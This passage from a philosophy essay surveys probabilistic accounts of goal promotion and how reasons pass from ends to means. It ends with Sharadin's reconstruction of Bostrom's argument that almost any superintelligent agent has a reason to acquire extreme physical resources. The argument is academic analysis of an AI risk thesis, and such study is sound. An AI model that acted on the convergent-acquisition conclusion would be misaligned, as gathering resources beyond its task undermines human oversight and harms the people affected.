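This works well in ordinary cases. Suppose you want $100 and have a 0.002 chance of getting it if you do nothing. Buying a ticket in a 100-ticket lottery with a single $100 prize raises your chance to 0.01, so it promotes your goal. Opening an umbrella under a canopy does not promote the goal of staying dry, because you would have stayed dry anyway.

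In an example from Sharadin, Artie has applied for a job at Princeton. The university has secretly decided to give him the job, but it will reject him if he does anything at all, even ask about his application. Doing nothing is therefore the only way for Artie to get the job. But Schroeder's baseline is the probability that Artie gets the job if he does nothing. Doing nothing can't raise the probability above that baseline, so on Schroeder's account it does not promote his goal.

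Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, point out that on this baseline nobody could ever have an instrumental reason to do nothing. Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline. It arises for any view on which promoting a goal means exceeding some baseline, because nobody could then have a reason just to stay at it. He also reports Daan Evers's earlier worry that it is unclear what counts as doing nothing, since we might describe the same inaction as being patient or standing firm.

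A defender of Schroeder could appeal to reasons *against* actions. If Artie does anything, he will lose the job, so he has a reason against every alternative to doing nothing. He then has most reason to do nothing, even though he has no reason in favour of it. Elson thinks this might be acceptable as an account of everyday speech, since it is a little odd to say that someone promoted an outcome by doing nothing. But he rejects it as an account of reasons, because Artie surely has a reason to keep quiet.

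### Compared with not doing it

Stephen Finlay's proposal, from 2006, avoids this problem by comparing an action with not performing that action:

Pr(G given A) > Pr(G given not A)

If Artie does anything, he will lose the job, so doing nothing now counts as promoting his goal. But suppose the hiring rules are different, and he can write to the department chair, the dean or the president. The chair and the dean would each give him the job, while the president would refuse. Artie writes to the chair, but if he had not, he would have written to the dean, so he is certain to get the job either way. On Finlay's baseline, writing to the chair does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he will achieve it.

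Sharadin modelled this case on one from Behrends and DiPaolo, in which Debbie faces three buttons. Pushing A or B would satisfy her desire, but pushing C would not. She pushes A, but if she hadn't, she would have pushed B. One could reply that since she would have lost nothing by not pushing A, pushing it doesn't promote her desire. Behrends and DiPaolo answer that she has more reason to push A than to push C, so she must have some reason to push A.

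This answer takes the same step from "more reason" to "some reason" that Kiesewetter and Gertken questioned in the case of the exhausting swim. Pushing A could be the better choice merely because there is a reason against pushing C. But the example doesn't need this step. Pushing A gives Debbie exactly what she wants, which is already a strong ground for thinking that she has a reason to do it.

Another possible defence is to treat Debbie's action as a single one, "pushing A or B". If she had not performed *that* action, her desire would have gone unsatisfied. Behrends and DiPaolo see no basis for this description. We can suppose that she has another reason to prefer A, and so intends to push A rather than just either one.

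### Compared with the chance just beforehand

A third possibility is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than it already was. Eden Lin defended a version of this view, on which the action must cause the increase:

Pr(G just after A) > Pr(G just before A)

Lin thinks that Debbie's case leaves out an important detail, which is whether there was any chance that she would push C. If there was, her desire was not yet certain to be satisfied, so Lin accepts that pushing A promoted it. If there was no such chance, her desire was already certain to be satisfied, so Lin accepts that pushing A did not promote it.

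Sharadin tests this baseline with another example about Artie, who now has the job and wants tenure. Artie can publish regularly, sporadically or not at all. He is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly.

| Plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does | Contribution to his overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular publication | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 |
| Sporadic publication | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
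| No publication | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

Before Artie adopts a plan, his chance of tenure is the sum of the last column, or about 0.911. Publishing regularly raises it to 0.95 and so promotes his goal. Publishing sporadically lowers it to 0.75, so on Lin's baseline it would *hinder* his getting tenure, even though it gives him a three-in-four chance and publishing nothing would give him almost none. Finlay's baseline has the same result, because if Artie does not publish sporadically, he will almost certainly publish regularly, and his chance of tenure would be about 0.93.

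Sharadin calls the result absurd, which may be too strong, since a colleague who saw Artie abandon his regular schedule might well say he had hurt his chances. The more serious problem is that the result depends on Artie's habits. Suppose he were lazy, with a 0.02 chance of publishing regularly and a 0.88 chance of publishing nothing. His chance of tenure beforehand would be only about 0.095, so publishing sporadically would greatly promote his goal. Yet sporadic publication would impress the tenure committee just as much whatever his habits were.

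Elson objects to both Finlay's and Lin's baselines because whether someone has a reason to do something should not depend on how likely she is to do it. He imagines that Debbie has only two buttons, A, which would satisfy her desire, and C, which would not. On Lin's baseline, she has a reason to push A as long as there is any chance she won't, but the reason disappears if she becomes certain to push it. We then can't explain why she is certain to push A by saying that she has a reason to and always acts on her reasons.

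Lin recognises the problem but doubts that anyone is ever literally certain to act in a particular way. Elson replies that such a case is no more artificial than the version of Debbie's case in which there is no chance of her pushing C, and Lin is willing to give a verdict about that version.

We could remove the agent's habits from the calculation by treating each of her options as equally likely. The baseline would then be her average chance of achieving the goal across all the options. But Rhys can buy any number of raffle tickets from none to all 500, so his average chance of winning is one half. He would have no reason to buy 10 tickets, or even 250, because neither would raise his chance above the baseline.

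Averages also depend on how we count the options. Suppose you could give a friend £100, £20 or £1 to spend on lottery tickets that cost £1 each. The average gift is about £40, so giving £20 would not promote your friend's winning. But if we counted five ways of making up £1 from the coins in your pocket as separate options, the average would fall below £20, and giving £20 would promote your friend's winning. Elson, who raises this kind of case, thinks the coins you have should make no difference to whether giving £20 promotes that end.

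### Better than the worst option

Elson proposes a much lower baseline. On his view, which he calls Minimal Probabilism, an action A promotes a goal G if and only if there is some action B that the agent is able to perform such that

Pr(G given A) > Pr(G given B)

An action therefore promotes a goal if it is better for the goal than the worst thing the agent could do, even if most of the alternatives are better still. Rhys promotes his winning the bicycle by buying any number of tickets from 1 to 500, and fails to promote it only if he buys none.

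This baseline avoids the problem with Schroeder's, which has the awkward implication that nobody can have a reason to do nothing. It implies instead that the worst thing someone could do for a goal does not promote it, which is not awkward.

Elson's baseline depends on what the agent can do, not on how likely she is to do it. Suppose Debbie can push button C but certainly won't. Pushing A still promotes her desire, because she could have done worse by pushing C. If C is in a locked glass case and she can push only A or B, her desire will be satisfied whatever she does, so pushing A does not promote it. Elson acknowledges that it is sometimes unclear what a person can do, such as whether an addict can avoid alcohol.

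He measures the *degree* of promotion separately, by ranking the agent's options by how likely the goal is given each one. When only one goal is at stake, this ranking is enough to determine what the agent has most reason to do. On this ranking, Rhys has most reason to buy all the tickets, and buying 400 would be better than buying 300. We need a baseline only to say which of the lower-ranked options the agent has any reason to take.

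The drawback of such a low baseline is that it implies people have a great many reasons. Elson imagines that he has $10,000 and wants to have $20,000 in ten years. His chance of success is 0.7 if he invests the money, 0.3 if he puts it in a savings account, and 0.1 if he does nothing. Giving half of it to charity would reduce his chance to 0.05, and giving it all away would reduce it to 0.01. On the minimal view, his desire to double his money gives him a reason to give half of it away, because his chance would be even lower if he gave it all away.

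Elson accepts this and offers several arguments to make it seem less strange. If he gave away half the money, he could say in mitigation that at least he had not given away everything, which seems to count in favour of what he did. He also imagines that he badly wants to donate something to his old college but doesn't care how much. Giving half the money would satisfy that desire as well as giving all of it, and he clearly ought to give half. He thinks this reveals a reason for giving half that he had even without the desire.

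The college example is inconclusive, because there is another explanation for why he should give half. His desire to double his money could give him a reason against giving half and a stronger reason against giving it all, without giving him a reason for either. Elson finds this explanation attractive, but he thinks that the baselines that would support it, especially Schroeder's, are subject to the problem with doing nothing.

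Elson says the extra reasons seem not to exist because they are too weak to be worth mentioning. Elson takes this explanation from Schroeder, who uses it to defend the claim that the president has a reason to launch the missile. Kiesewetter and Gertken's replies to Schroeder apply here too.

On Elson's view, there is also a reason both for and against every option between the best and the worst. Justin Snedegar, whose theory of reasons is based on comparisons, argues that a single fact cannot count both for and against an action in light of the same objective. Elson replies with the example of someone whose only aim is to find the strongest coffee. There is weak coffee in the bathroom, fairly strong coffee in the study and espresso in the kitchen. The fact that there is fairly strong coffee in the study is a reason to go there, given the weak coffee in the bathroom, and a reason not to, given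 the espresso in the kitchen.

### One action rather than another

If the coffee in the study is a reason to go there only in comparison with the bathroom, perhaps the comparison should be part of what we mean by promotion. Sharadin and Dellsén argue that an action never simply promotes a goal. It promotes the goal *rather than* some other action does. In its probabilistic form, their view is that doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if

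Pr(G given A) > Pr(G given B)

This is the same inequality as Elson's, but B is now a particular alternative that we have to specify. Pushing A rather than C promotes Debbie's desire, while pushing A rather than B does not. Both the minimal view and the contrastive view avoid the failures of the earlier baselines:

| Artie's action | Verdict on the baseline that failed | Minimal view | Contrastive view |
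|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, when anything else would lose him the job | Does not promote his goal (compared with doing nothing) | Promotes it, since asking about the job would be worse | Promotes it rather than asking about the job |
| Writing to the chair, when he would otherwise write to the dean | Does not promote his goal (compared with not doing it) | Promotes it, since writing to the president would be worse | Promotes it rather than writing to the president, but not rather than writing to the dean |
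| Publishing sporadically, when he would probably publish regularly | Hinders his goal (compared with the chance beforehand) | Promotes it, since not publishing would be worse | Promotes it rather than not publishing, but not rather than publishing regularly |

In everyday speech, people say that buying a ticket promotes winning the lottery without naming an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as shorthand for a comparison with an alternative that the context supplies, usually not doing the action. This would explain why Finlay's baseline seemed so natural, and why Schroeder's did too, since sometimes the obvious alternative is to do nothing.

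If instrumental reasons depend on promotion, they are contrastive too. Debbie has a reason to push A rather than C, but no reason to push A rather than B. Sharadin later relies on this consequence in his argument against Bostrom.

Elson thinks that Debbie plainly promotes her desire by pushing A, and he finds it unsatisfying to say that this depends on the context. He also points out that the main argument for the contrastive view is that every fixed baseline fails, so the argument is unsound if his own baseline succeeds.

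An action promotes a goal on Elson's view exactly when, for at least one available alternative, doing the action rather than that alternative promotes the goal on the contrastive view. So the two views agree on every comparison between a pair of options. They disagree only about whether there is a further fact, beyond these comparisons, about whether the action promotes the goal.

The contrastive view does better with the money case. Few people would deny that someone who wants to double his money has a reason to give away half of it *rather than all of it*. It sounds wrong only when we drop the comparison and say that he has a reason to give away half. But people often seem to have reasons without qualification, and the contrastive view has to explain each of these as a comparison that the speaker left out.

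Contrastive views also differ from one another. Snedegar holds that, relative to a set of options, there is a reason for an action only if it promotes the objective better than every other option in the set. On this view, if the set includes everything Rhys could do, he has no reason to buy 499 tickets, because he could buy 500. Elson objects that this confuses having some reason to do something with having most reason to do it. Sharadin and Dellsén's account of promotion does not by itself imply this result, because it compares actions in pairs, and buying 499 tickets rather than 498 promotes Rhys's winning.

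### Whether any baseline will work

Behrends and DiPaolo drew a more radical conclusion from their examples. They suggested that an action may promote a goal without making it more probable, and that promotion may not be a matter of probability at all.

Behrends and DiPaolo's example of Julie is the best support for this. Julie has one button in front of her and knows that pushing it will satisfy her desire. She doesn't know that if she fails to push it, a man called Black will make sure her desire is satisfied anyway. She pushes the button, so Black does nothing. Behrends and DiPaolo find it implausible that Black's mere presence could prevent Julie from promoting her desire, when he plays no part in how she satisfies it.

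Neither Elson's view nor the contrastive view avoids this problem. Julie is certain to get what she wants whether or not she pushes the button, so if those are her only options, pushing it is not better than any alternative. In *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), Behrends and DiPaolo surveyed three answers to the Baseline Question, found all of them unsatisfactory, and concluded that there are significant hurdles to finding a better one.

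Elson accepts that Julie does not promote her desire, and he argues that causing an outcome is not always enough to promote it. Suppose Smith will die of old age later this century unless you shoot him today. If you shoot him, you cause his death, but Elson finds it obvious that you do not promote his being dead by the end of the century, since that was going to happen anyway. Similarly, everything we do may be part of the causal chain that leads to the heat death of the universe, but it would be strange to say that pacing around a room promotes it.

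Someone convinced by Julie's case might simply disagree about Smith. But her case may be convincing partly because she doesn't know about Black. As far as she can tell, pushing the button makes a great difference to whether she gets what she wants. If the probabilities are her own degrees of confidence, as Sharadin and Dellsén allow, then pushing the button does promote her desire. It doesn't if we use the objective chances, and it is much less clear that this is a mistake. Telling Julie about Black would be giving her good news, and she would no longer need to push the button.

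### Making the world fit the goal

Sharadin proposed a different kind of account in 2015. People change their beliefs to match the world, but try to change the world to match their goals. He suggested that someone can promote a goal by making the world match it more closely, even if this does not make her any more likely to achieve it.

We can rank possible worlds by how well they fit a goal G. An action promotes G if and only if the world in which the agent performs it ranks strictly higher than the actual world just before she acts. Suppose Sia's goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach. A world in which she has counted 99% of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted 50%, so counting each grain promotes her goal.

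The main motivation for this view comes from goals that no one could achieve. One example is the goal of achieving nothing. Anyone who achieved it would have achieved one of her goals, and so would have achieved something. The probability of achieving it is therefore always zero, and no action can raise that probability above any baseline. Yet someone with this goal seems to have a reason to take a pill that will prevent her from achieving many of her other goals, because she would come closer to achieving nothing. Sharadin's other example is a person who wants to live forever and could take a pill that would extend her life by a thousand years.

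Several philosophers have replied that the reason to take the pill comes from a different desire. Someone who wants to achieve nothing presumably also wants to achieve *as little as possible*, and the pill makes her more likely to satisfy that desire. DiPaolo and Behrends complained that Sharadin had overlooked such neighbouring desires. Sharadin replied in *Checking the Neighborhood* (2016) that we still have to explain why she has a reason to want to achieve as little as possible, and that the best explanation is that wanting this promotes her goal of achieving nothing. This assumes that she needs a reason for the neighbouring desire, which his critics could deny.

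Lin tried to settle the question by stipulating that she has no neighbouring desire and that taking the pill would be mildly unpleasant. He thought she would then have more reason to refuse the pill than to take it, however slight the unpleasantness, and that her impossible goal therefore gives her no reason at all. Sharadin and Dellsén do not share his intuition. They add that even if he were right about what she should do, impossible goals might still give reasons that are always weaker than other reasons.

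They also imagine that she can choose between two pills, the stronger of which would frustrate one more desire than the other. They find it "bewildering" that she would have no more reason to take the stronger pill, but Elson finds this entirely natural.

To get past this stalemate, Elson looks for impossible goals that don't usually come with a neighbouring desire. Someone who wants to achieve nothing probably has a religious conviction that satisfying desires is bad, so she would also want few of them satisfied. If we insist that she has no such further desire, she becomes so unusual that we should not trust our intuitions about her much.

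He imagines that he is in Montreal and wants to drive across Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific. The world has run out of fuel, and he has only enough left to reach Saskatchewan, about halfway. A world in which he drives to Saskatchewan seems to fit his goal better than one in which he stays at home. But if he has no chance of reaching the coast, the drive would be pointless. In another example, someone's greatest desire is to visit another star in her lifetime, which she knows is impossible. It would be strange to think this desire gives her a reason to take the lift to the top of a tall building, even if that would bring her slightly closer to a star.

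These objections are stronger than those in the dispute over the pills, because they don't depend on an agent with bizarre desires. They suggest that getting closer to a goal matters only when getting part of the way is worth something. Sharadin and Dellsén could insist that there is a very weak reason to go up in the lift. But then the fit-based view would also yield too many reasons, and Elson argues that adding or removing desires can't fix this, although it can help when a probabilistic view yields too few.

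Fit alone also gives the wrong result in simple cases of chance. Suppose again that you want $100 and can buy a $1 lottery ticket. You will almost certainly lose, and the world fits your goal slightly less well without your dollar than with it. To avoid saying that buying the ticket hinders your goal, Sharadin originally held that an action promotes a goal if it increases either the world's fit with the goal or the probability of achieving it.

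He and Dellsén later rejected this combination. Suppose Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. She could trade them all for one of the 100 tickets in a lottery with a prize of 100 bars. The trade raises her chance of getting 100 bars from zero to 0.01, so on the combined view it promotes her goal, even though she will probably end up with no chocolate. Or suppose she has no chocolate but holds 49 of the 100 tickets, and could trade them all for a single bar. On the combined view, this trade also promotes her goal, because having one bar instead of none improves the fit between the world and her goal, even though she would give up a 49% chance of getting all 100 bars.

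Their solution is to combine fit and probability in a single number, called expected fit. They score each possible outcome from 0, where the goal is completely frustrated, to 1, where the agent fully achieves it. The expected fit of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EF(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of Pr(o given A) × F(o)

where F(o) is the score of outcome o. Doing A rather than B promotes the goal if and only if EF(A) is greater than EF(B). They keep the comparison between two actions because a fixed baseline for expected fit would run into the same counterexamples as before.

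Suppose that each chocolate bar adds 0.01 to the score. If Annie keeps her 49 bars, the expected fit is 0.49, and if she trades them for a ticket, it is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. If she keeps her 49 tickets, the expected fit is 0.49 × 1, or 0.49, and if she trades them for one bar, it is 0.01. Neither trade promotes her goal. The exact scores hardly matter, because the first trade would promote her goal only if having 49 bars scored less than one hundredth as much as having 100.

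Elson objects that expected fit leaves no room for all-or-nothing goals, where partial success gives an agent no reason to act. Sharadin and Dellsén could answer that the scores depend on how much an agent cares about complete success, as they are inclined to think. If only complete success counted, every other outcome would score 0, and expected fit would equal the probability of achieving the goal. There would then be no reason to drive to Saskatchewan. But if we scored the goal of achieving nothing in the same way, there would be no reason to take the pill either. To keep the reason to take the pill without the reason to drive, they would have to explain why partial success counts for the ascetic but not for the driver, and the resemblance between a world and a goal does not seem enough to explain this.

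## How much of a reason reaches the means

An editor asks two academics, Professor Procrastinate and Professor Dispatch, to review a book. Each has a reason to write the review, and each must accept the commission first. Dispatch will very likely write it if he accepts, while Procrastinate very likely won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adapts the case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, suggests that Procrastinate may therefore have less reason to accept. If every necessary means inherited the full weight of the reason for the end, he would have just as much reason to accept as Dispatch, since accepting is equally necessary for both. To explain the difference, we need a rule for how much of the reason passes from the end to the means.

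### Weight in proportion to the rise in probability

Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, offers an exact rule. He starts from a list of options that covers everything the agent could do and from which she can do only one thing. Like Elson, he compares each action with the worst option for the end, and he counts it as a means if it makes the end more probable than that option would. If the reason for the end has weight g, the weight w that passes to the action is

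w = g × (Pr(end given the action) − Pr(end given the worst option))

Suppose a philosopher's reason to finish a paper has a weight of 100, and she has three ways to spend the day.

| Option | Chance that she finishes the paper | Weight inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0.75 | 100 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 50 |
| Go to the park | 0.50 | 100 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 25 |
| Go to the cinema | 0.25 | 0 |

The rule also gives different weights to the two professors' acceptances. If each is certain not to write the review unless he accepts, and after accepting Procrastinate has a 0.1 chance of writing it and Dispatch a 0.9 chance, then a tenth of the reason's weight passes to Procrastinate's acceptance and nine tenths to Dispatch's. The full weight passes to a necessary means only when taking it makes the end certain.

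Bedke insists on comparing all the options with the same baseline. Suppose the philosopher could also work in a coffee shop, where her chance of finishing the paper is 0.75, the same as at home. She will in fact go to the coffee shop, and if she didn't, she would go to the cinema. If we compared each option with what she would otherwise do, going to the coffee shop would inherit a weight of 50, but staying home would inherit none, because she would otherwise be in the coffee shop. The weights would differ even though the two options are equally good ways of getting the paper written.

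If two options share a baseline, their weights differ by g times the difference between their probabilities, whatever the baseline is. As on Elson's view, the baseline affects only whether there is any reason to take the poorer options.

Bedke rejects a baseline of zero, on which any action that gives the end some chance can be a means to it. He objects that going to the cinema would then count as a means to finishing the paper, although none of the philosopher's other options makes finishing less likely. But a zero baseline has the advantage that the weight of an option doesn't depend on the other options. On Bedke's own view, going to the cinema would become a means to finishing the paper if the philosopher could also throw her only copy into a lake. He admits to being "conflicted" about this and calls the zero baseline "a close second".

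How much reason there is to take a means also depends on whether the list of options includes combinations of actions. Suppose the philosopher has a 0.5 chance of finishing her paper if she stays home, because she may play video games, and a 0.75 chance if she goes to the park, because she will injure herself there and write in hospital. She then has more reason to go to the park. But if the list includes staying home *and working on the paper*, which would make her certain to finish, she has more reason to do that. Similarly, Procrastinate's acceptance inherits little of the end's weight, but "accept and then write the review" would inherit all of it. Bedke leaves open whether there is one right list for deciding what to do or for judging what someone did.

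### The chance of being what helps

Niko Kolodny's rival principle, General Transmission, is based on whether the action itself contributes to the end. As Brunero quotes it, a reason for an end is also a reason for an action if there is some chance that the action, or part of it, will help to bring the end about "nonsuperfluously". The strength of the new reason depends on that chance and on the strength of the original reason. The principle does not apply to reasons it has produced, which avoids the problem of subversion.

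In *Instrumental reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper apply the principle to an unusual case. Someone thinking of giving his niece a rubber duck has a reason to find out whether it contains harmful chemicals. If it does, believing that it does would constitute achieving that aim, so he has a reason to believe it, and the reason grows stronger as the evidence does. "Helping" here therefore includes constituting the achievement of an aim as well as causing it.

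Bedke argues that the chance of helping is the wrong measure. In his example, a rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and an interceptor already in flight has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. You can do nothing, fire a second interceptor, or send an electromagnetic pulse. The second interceptor has a 0.5 chance of hitting if the first misses, so firing it raises the chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. If the pulse fails, the first interceptor may still hit, so the overall chance is 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.70.

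| Option | Chance of stopping the warhead | Rise above doing nothing | Chance that the option helps | Chance that it helps and is not superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second interceptor | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pulse | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Doing nothing is the worst option, so on Bedke's formula there is more reason to fire the interceptor than to send the pulse. But the interceptor can help only if the first one misses, so it has a 0.25 chance of being what stops the warhead. The pulse has a 0.40 chance. If a reason's strength depends on the chance of helping, there is more reason to send the pulse. Bedke thinks this is the wrong result, and it is hard to disagree, since the point is to stop the warhead and that is more likely if the interceptor is fired.

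Kolodny wants us to read "helps to bring about" broadly. Bedke accepts that, on a broad enough reading, the actions that help might be exactly those that make the end more probable. But he replies that we might then just as well talk about probability, which is clearer.

Kolodny can give a better answer by relying on the word "nonsuperfluously" instead of stretching "helps". A means is superfluous if the end would have come about without it. In half of the cases where the pulse disables the warhead, the first interceptor would have hit it anyway, so the chance that the pulse helps and is not superfluous is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. That is less than the interceptor's 0.25, and each figure now equals the rise in probability from that means. Bedke's objection works only against a version of the principle without this word.

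Kolodny could have justified the restriction without the missile case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a doctor who is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first, then combine with it to form a third drug that relieves the pain. The second drug would help bring about the relief, but the patient would have had relief without it. However little effort it would take to give the second drug, the doctor should not bother, which suggests that there is no reason to give it at all.

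That inference is weaker than it looks. Bedke considers a similar argument by Eden Lin, about pressing a button for something that will happen anyway, and points out that the end might provide equal reason for pressing and for doing nothing. Any small drawback to pressing would then be enough to favour doing nothing. Likewise, there might be as much reason to give the second drug as to withhold it. The missile case supports the restriction better, because without the restriction Kolodny's principle favours an option that makes the end less likely.

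The two accounts still differ over actions that could either help or hinder. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, discusses Nancy Cartwright's example of the contraceptive pill, which can cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. Suppose the pill would save two women in a thousand from thrombosis and cause it in three who would otherwise have stayed healthy. If a woman can't tell which group she is in, General Transmission implies that she has a reason to take the pill, proportional to the chance that it would save her, and a stronger reason not to take it, proportional to the chance that it would harm her. Bedke's formula implies that she has only a reason not to take it, proportional to the difference between those chances. Both accounts imply that she does better without the pill, and by the same margin.

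### A lucky slice and a boxer's tell

Bedke's theory requires every means to make its end more probable, but a lucky golf shot seems to be an exception. Ann wants a hole in one. She slices the ball, and although a slice is normally less likely than a clean shot to go in, this one does. Her slice seems to have been a means to her end, because it caused the hole in one.

Bedke replies that "her slice" could refer to two different actions. If it means slicing the ball in exactly the way she did, it may well have made the hole in one very likely, or even certain on some theories of probability. But Ann can't choose to slice a ball in exactly that way, and a means has to be under the agent's control. If "her slice" means slicing the ball in some way or other, she can choose to do that and it does lower her chances, but it is much less clear that it caused the hole in one, because most slices would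 have missed.

The worst-option baseline makes the case even easier for Bedke, because Ann could have picked up her ball and gone home, and even an ordinary slice gave her a better chance than that. The case is a problem for him only if slicing was her worst option. If someone found a convincing example of that kind, he says, we would have to weigh it against the simplicity of a theory that uses probability to explain both what a means is and how much weight it inherits.

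Kolodny's example of a boxer raises the opposite difficulty. The boxer grits his teeth whenever he is about to throw a punch. He is much more likely to land a punch if he grits his teeth, because he never throws one without doing so. But gritting his teeth is not a means to landing a punch, and it even warns his opponent.

If the boxer can't control his habit of gritting his teeth, Bedke rules it out for the same reason as Ann's exact slice. If he can, Bedke relies on a further clause in his definition, that the end must be more probable *partly in virtue of* the action. Throwing the punch makes it likely to land, while gritting his teeth only accompanies the throw. Kolodny answers that gritting his teeth doesn't help.

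Bedke notes that his clause also bears on Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing a smaller sum. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the $1 million. But the predictor has already acted, so your choice arguably doesn't make the $1 million any more likely to be there, and taking only that box might not be the best means of getting the most money.

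Stegenga objects that Kolodny supports a clear notion, probability, with an obscure one, bringing something about. The same objection applies to Bedke's "in virtue of". Stegenga tries to avoid both notions by choosing the cases to compare more carefully. On this approach, we look at boxers in general and compare those who are alike in every other means to landing a punch. Among these, boxers who give themselves away by gritting their teeth land fewer punches, so the reason to land a punch is a reason *not* to grit one's teeth. This is a good result, but the comparison requires us to know already what the other means are. So none of the three accounts explains what a means is in terms of probability alone.

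Bedke has a general argument against adding conditions to his own. Suppose Alice has two equally important ends and must choose between two actions. The first would raise the probability of each end by 0.5. The second would raise the probability of one end by 0.5 and of the other by 0.99, but it lacks some extra feature that a theory requires for it to count as a means to the latter end. On that theory, Alice would have more reason to take the first action, even though the second does more for what she ultimately cares about. The argument is persuasive against features that have nothing to do with making the end more likely, but it doesn't count against Kolodny's requirement of helping if "helping" just means making the end more likely.

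### Stegenga's likelihood ratio

Stegenga measures transmission with a formula that scientists use to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis:

LR = Pr(means given the end) / Pr(means given that the end does not come about)

A reason passes to the means if this ratio is greater than 1, and more of it passes as the ratio rises. Suppose 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, compared with 60% of those who don't. The ratio is about 1.3, so a reason to lose weight gives you a moderate reason to exercise. Suppose 98% of people with tenure-track jobs in philosophy have a doctorate from a top university, compared with 0.1% of people in other jobs. The ratio is then 980, and Stegenga calls such a doctorate a practical necessity.

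Stegenga's ratio is meant to avoid several problems. One is that an action can leave a positive chance of the end without being a means to it. A man who drinks a lot of whiskey and ends the evening in a fight will probably still be alive after midnight, but the fight is not a means to surviving until then. Another is that on baselines like Lin's, people have less reason to do something the more likely they are to do it, an objection Kolodny also raised. Stegenga argues that the probability of the action cancels out in his ratio. He also wants to avoid Broome's conclusion that permissive principles give someone a reason to kill himself so as not to feel hungry.

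The ratio doesn't solve the problem of suicide. By Bayes's theorem, it equals the odds of the end given the means, divided by the odds of the end beforehand, so it is greater than 1 exactly when the means makes the end more likely. Stegenga says that killing oneself makes avoiding hunger more likely but that the ratio is below 1, and these can't both be true. He gets the low figure by counting, among people who avoid hunger, only those who killed themselves in order to avoid it. He makes a similar mistake when he argues that a reason to get rich is no reason to buy a lottery ticket. He counts only the rich people who won the lottery and leaves out those who bought losing tickets and got rich some other way.

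The ratio doesn't remove the influence of habit either, because the odds of the end beforehand depend partly on how likely the agent is to act. Suppose a student has a 0.9 chance of doing well in an exam if she studies and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't. If she studies half the time, the ratio is 9. If she studies nine times out of ten, it is only about 2. Stegenga's characters Slacker Sara and Diligent Deb differ in this way, and he counts the result in favour of his measure, since it would be pointless to advise Deb to study. But the advice may be pointless only because Deb is going to study anyway, not because she has less reason to. Bedke's formula gives both students the same reason to study, with 0.8 of the weight of the reason to do well.

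The ratio is undefined when a means is certain to work, because it then requires dividing by zero. If flipping a switch always lights the room, the probability that someone in a dark room has just flipped it is zero. To avoid this, Stegenga suggests subtracting one probability from the other instead, or denying that any means is ever certain to work. The ratio also has no upper limit and leaves out how important the end is, so comparing a reason to exercise with a reason to get a doctorate would require a further rule.

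### A reason, and a reason of some weight

For Bedke and Kolodny, an action needs only to be slightly better than the worst option, or to have a slight chance of helping, for there to be a reason to do it. But their accounts also make many of these reasons very weak. If winning a lottery has a weight of 100 and a ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, the reason to buy the ticket has a weight of 0.0001, and the walk to the shop could easily outweigh it. So showing that there is a reason to do something does not show that the reason has any significant weight.

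Some of the reasons that critics find absurd are not weak in this way. In the earlier example, the president could cure his headache with a pill or a nuclear missile. Both are certain to work, so Bedke's formula gives them exactly the same weight from his reason to be rid of the pain. If the reason to launch the missile is too weak to mention, that is because a mild headache matters little compared with the deaths, not because weight was lost between the end and the means. Bedke would count the deaths as an "anti-end", something the president has an ultimate reason *against* bringing about, which passes negative weight to the launch. So a theory on which transmission comes in degrees still implies that there is a reason to launch the missile, and Kiesewetter and Gertken, who set aside the question of weight, could make the same objection to it.

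A slight rise in probability can also produce a strong reason if the end is important enough. A one-in-a-thousand improvement in the chance of stopping a warhead may matter far more than a guaranteed cure for a headache. The strength of a reason is harder to judge when one means serves many ends, as money does. Bedke warns against simply adding up the weights. Staying home might raise a philosopher's chance of finishing a paper by 0.5 and her chance of marking a pile of essays by 0.5, but she may not have time for both. If the ends were having dinner and listening to music, she could achieve them together. Some ends may also matter in such different ways that no single scale can measure them.

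Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips shows that a reason can exist and still have very little weight. Suppose the agent's goal has a weight of 100, and that checking its work and correcting any mistake raises the chance that it has 32 paperclips from 0.99 to 0.999. A second check raises the chance to 0.9999. The reason to make the first check rather than stop has a weight of 0.9, and the reason to make the second has a weight of 0.09. There will always be a reason for one more check, but after a few checks almost any other use for the resources would outweigh it.

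## The argument from promotion to convergent reasons

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as an argument about whether a reason exists, and leaves aside how much the reason weighs. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources if and only if, and because, doing so promotes one of its goals.
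2. Almost whatever such an agent's goals are, trying to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. If an agent has a goal that the second premise covers, such as counting grains of sand, then extreme acquisition promotes that goal. The first premise then implies that the agent has a reason for extreme acquisition. This holds for every goal the second premise covers, so the conclusion has no more exceptions than the second premise does.

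This reasoning uses only the "if" half of promotionalism: *if* an action promotes one of an agent's goals, the agent has an instrumental reason to do it. Sharadin points this out in a footnote. The "only if" half rules out instrumental reasons from any other source, which doesn't matter to someone trying to show that a reason exists. A critic can block the argument for a particular goal by showing that extreme acquisition does not promote it. But to show that the agent has no instrumental reason for extreme acquisition, the critic also needs the "only if" half.

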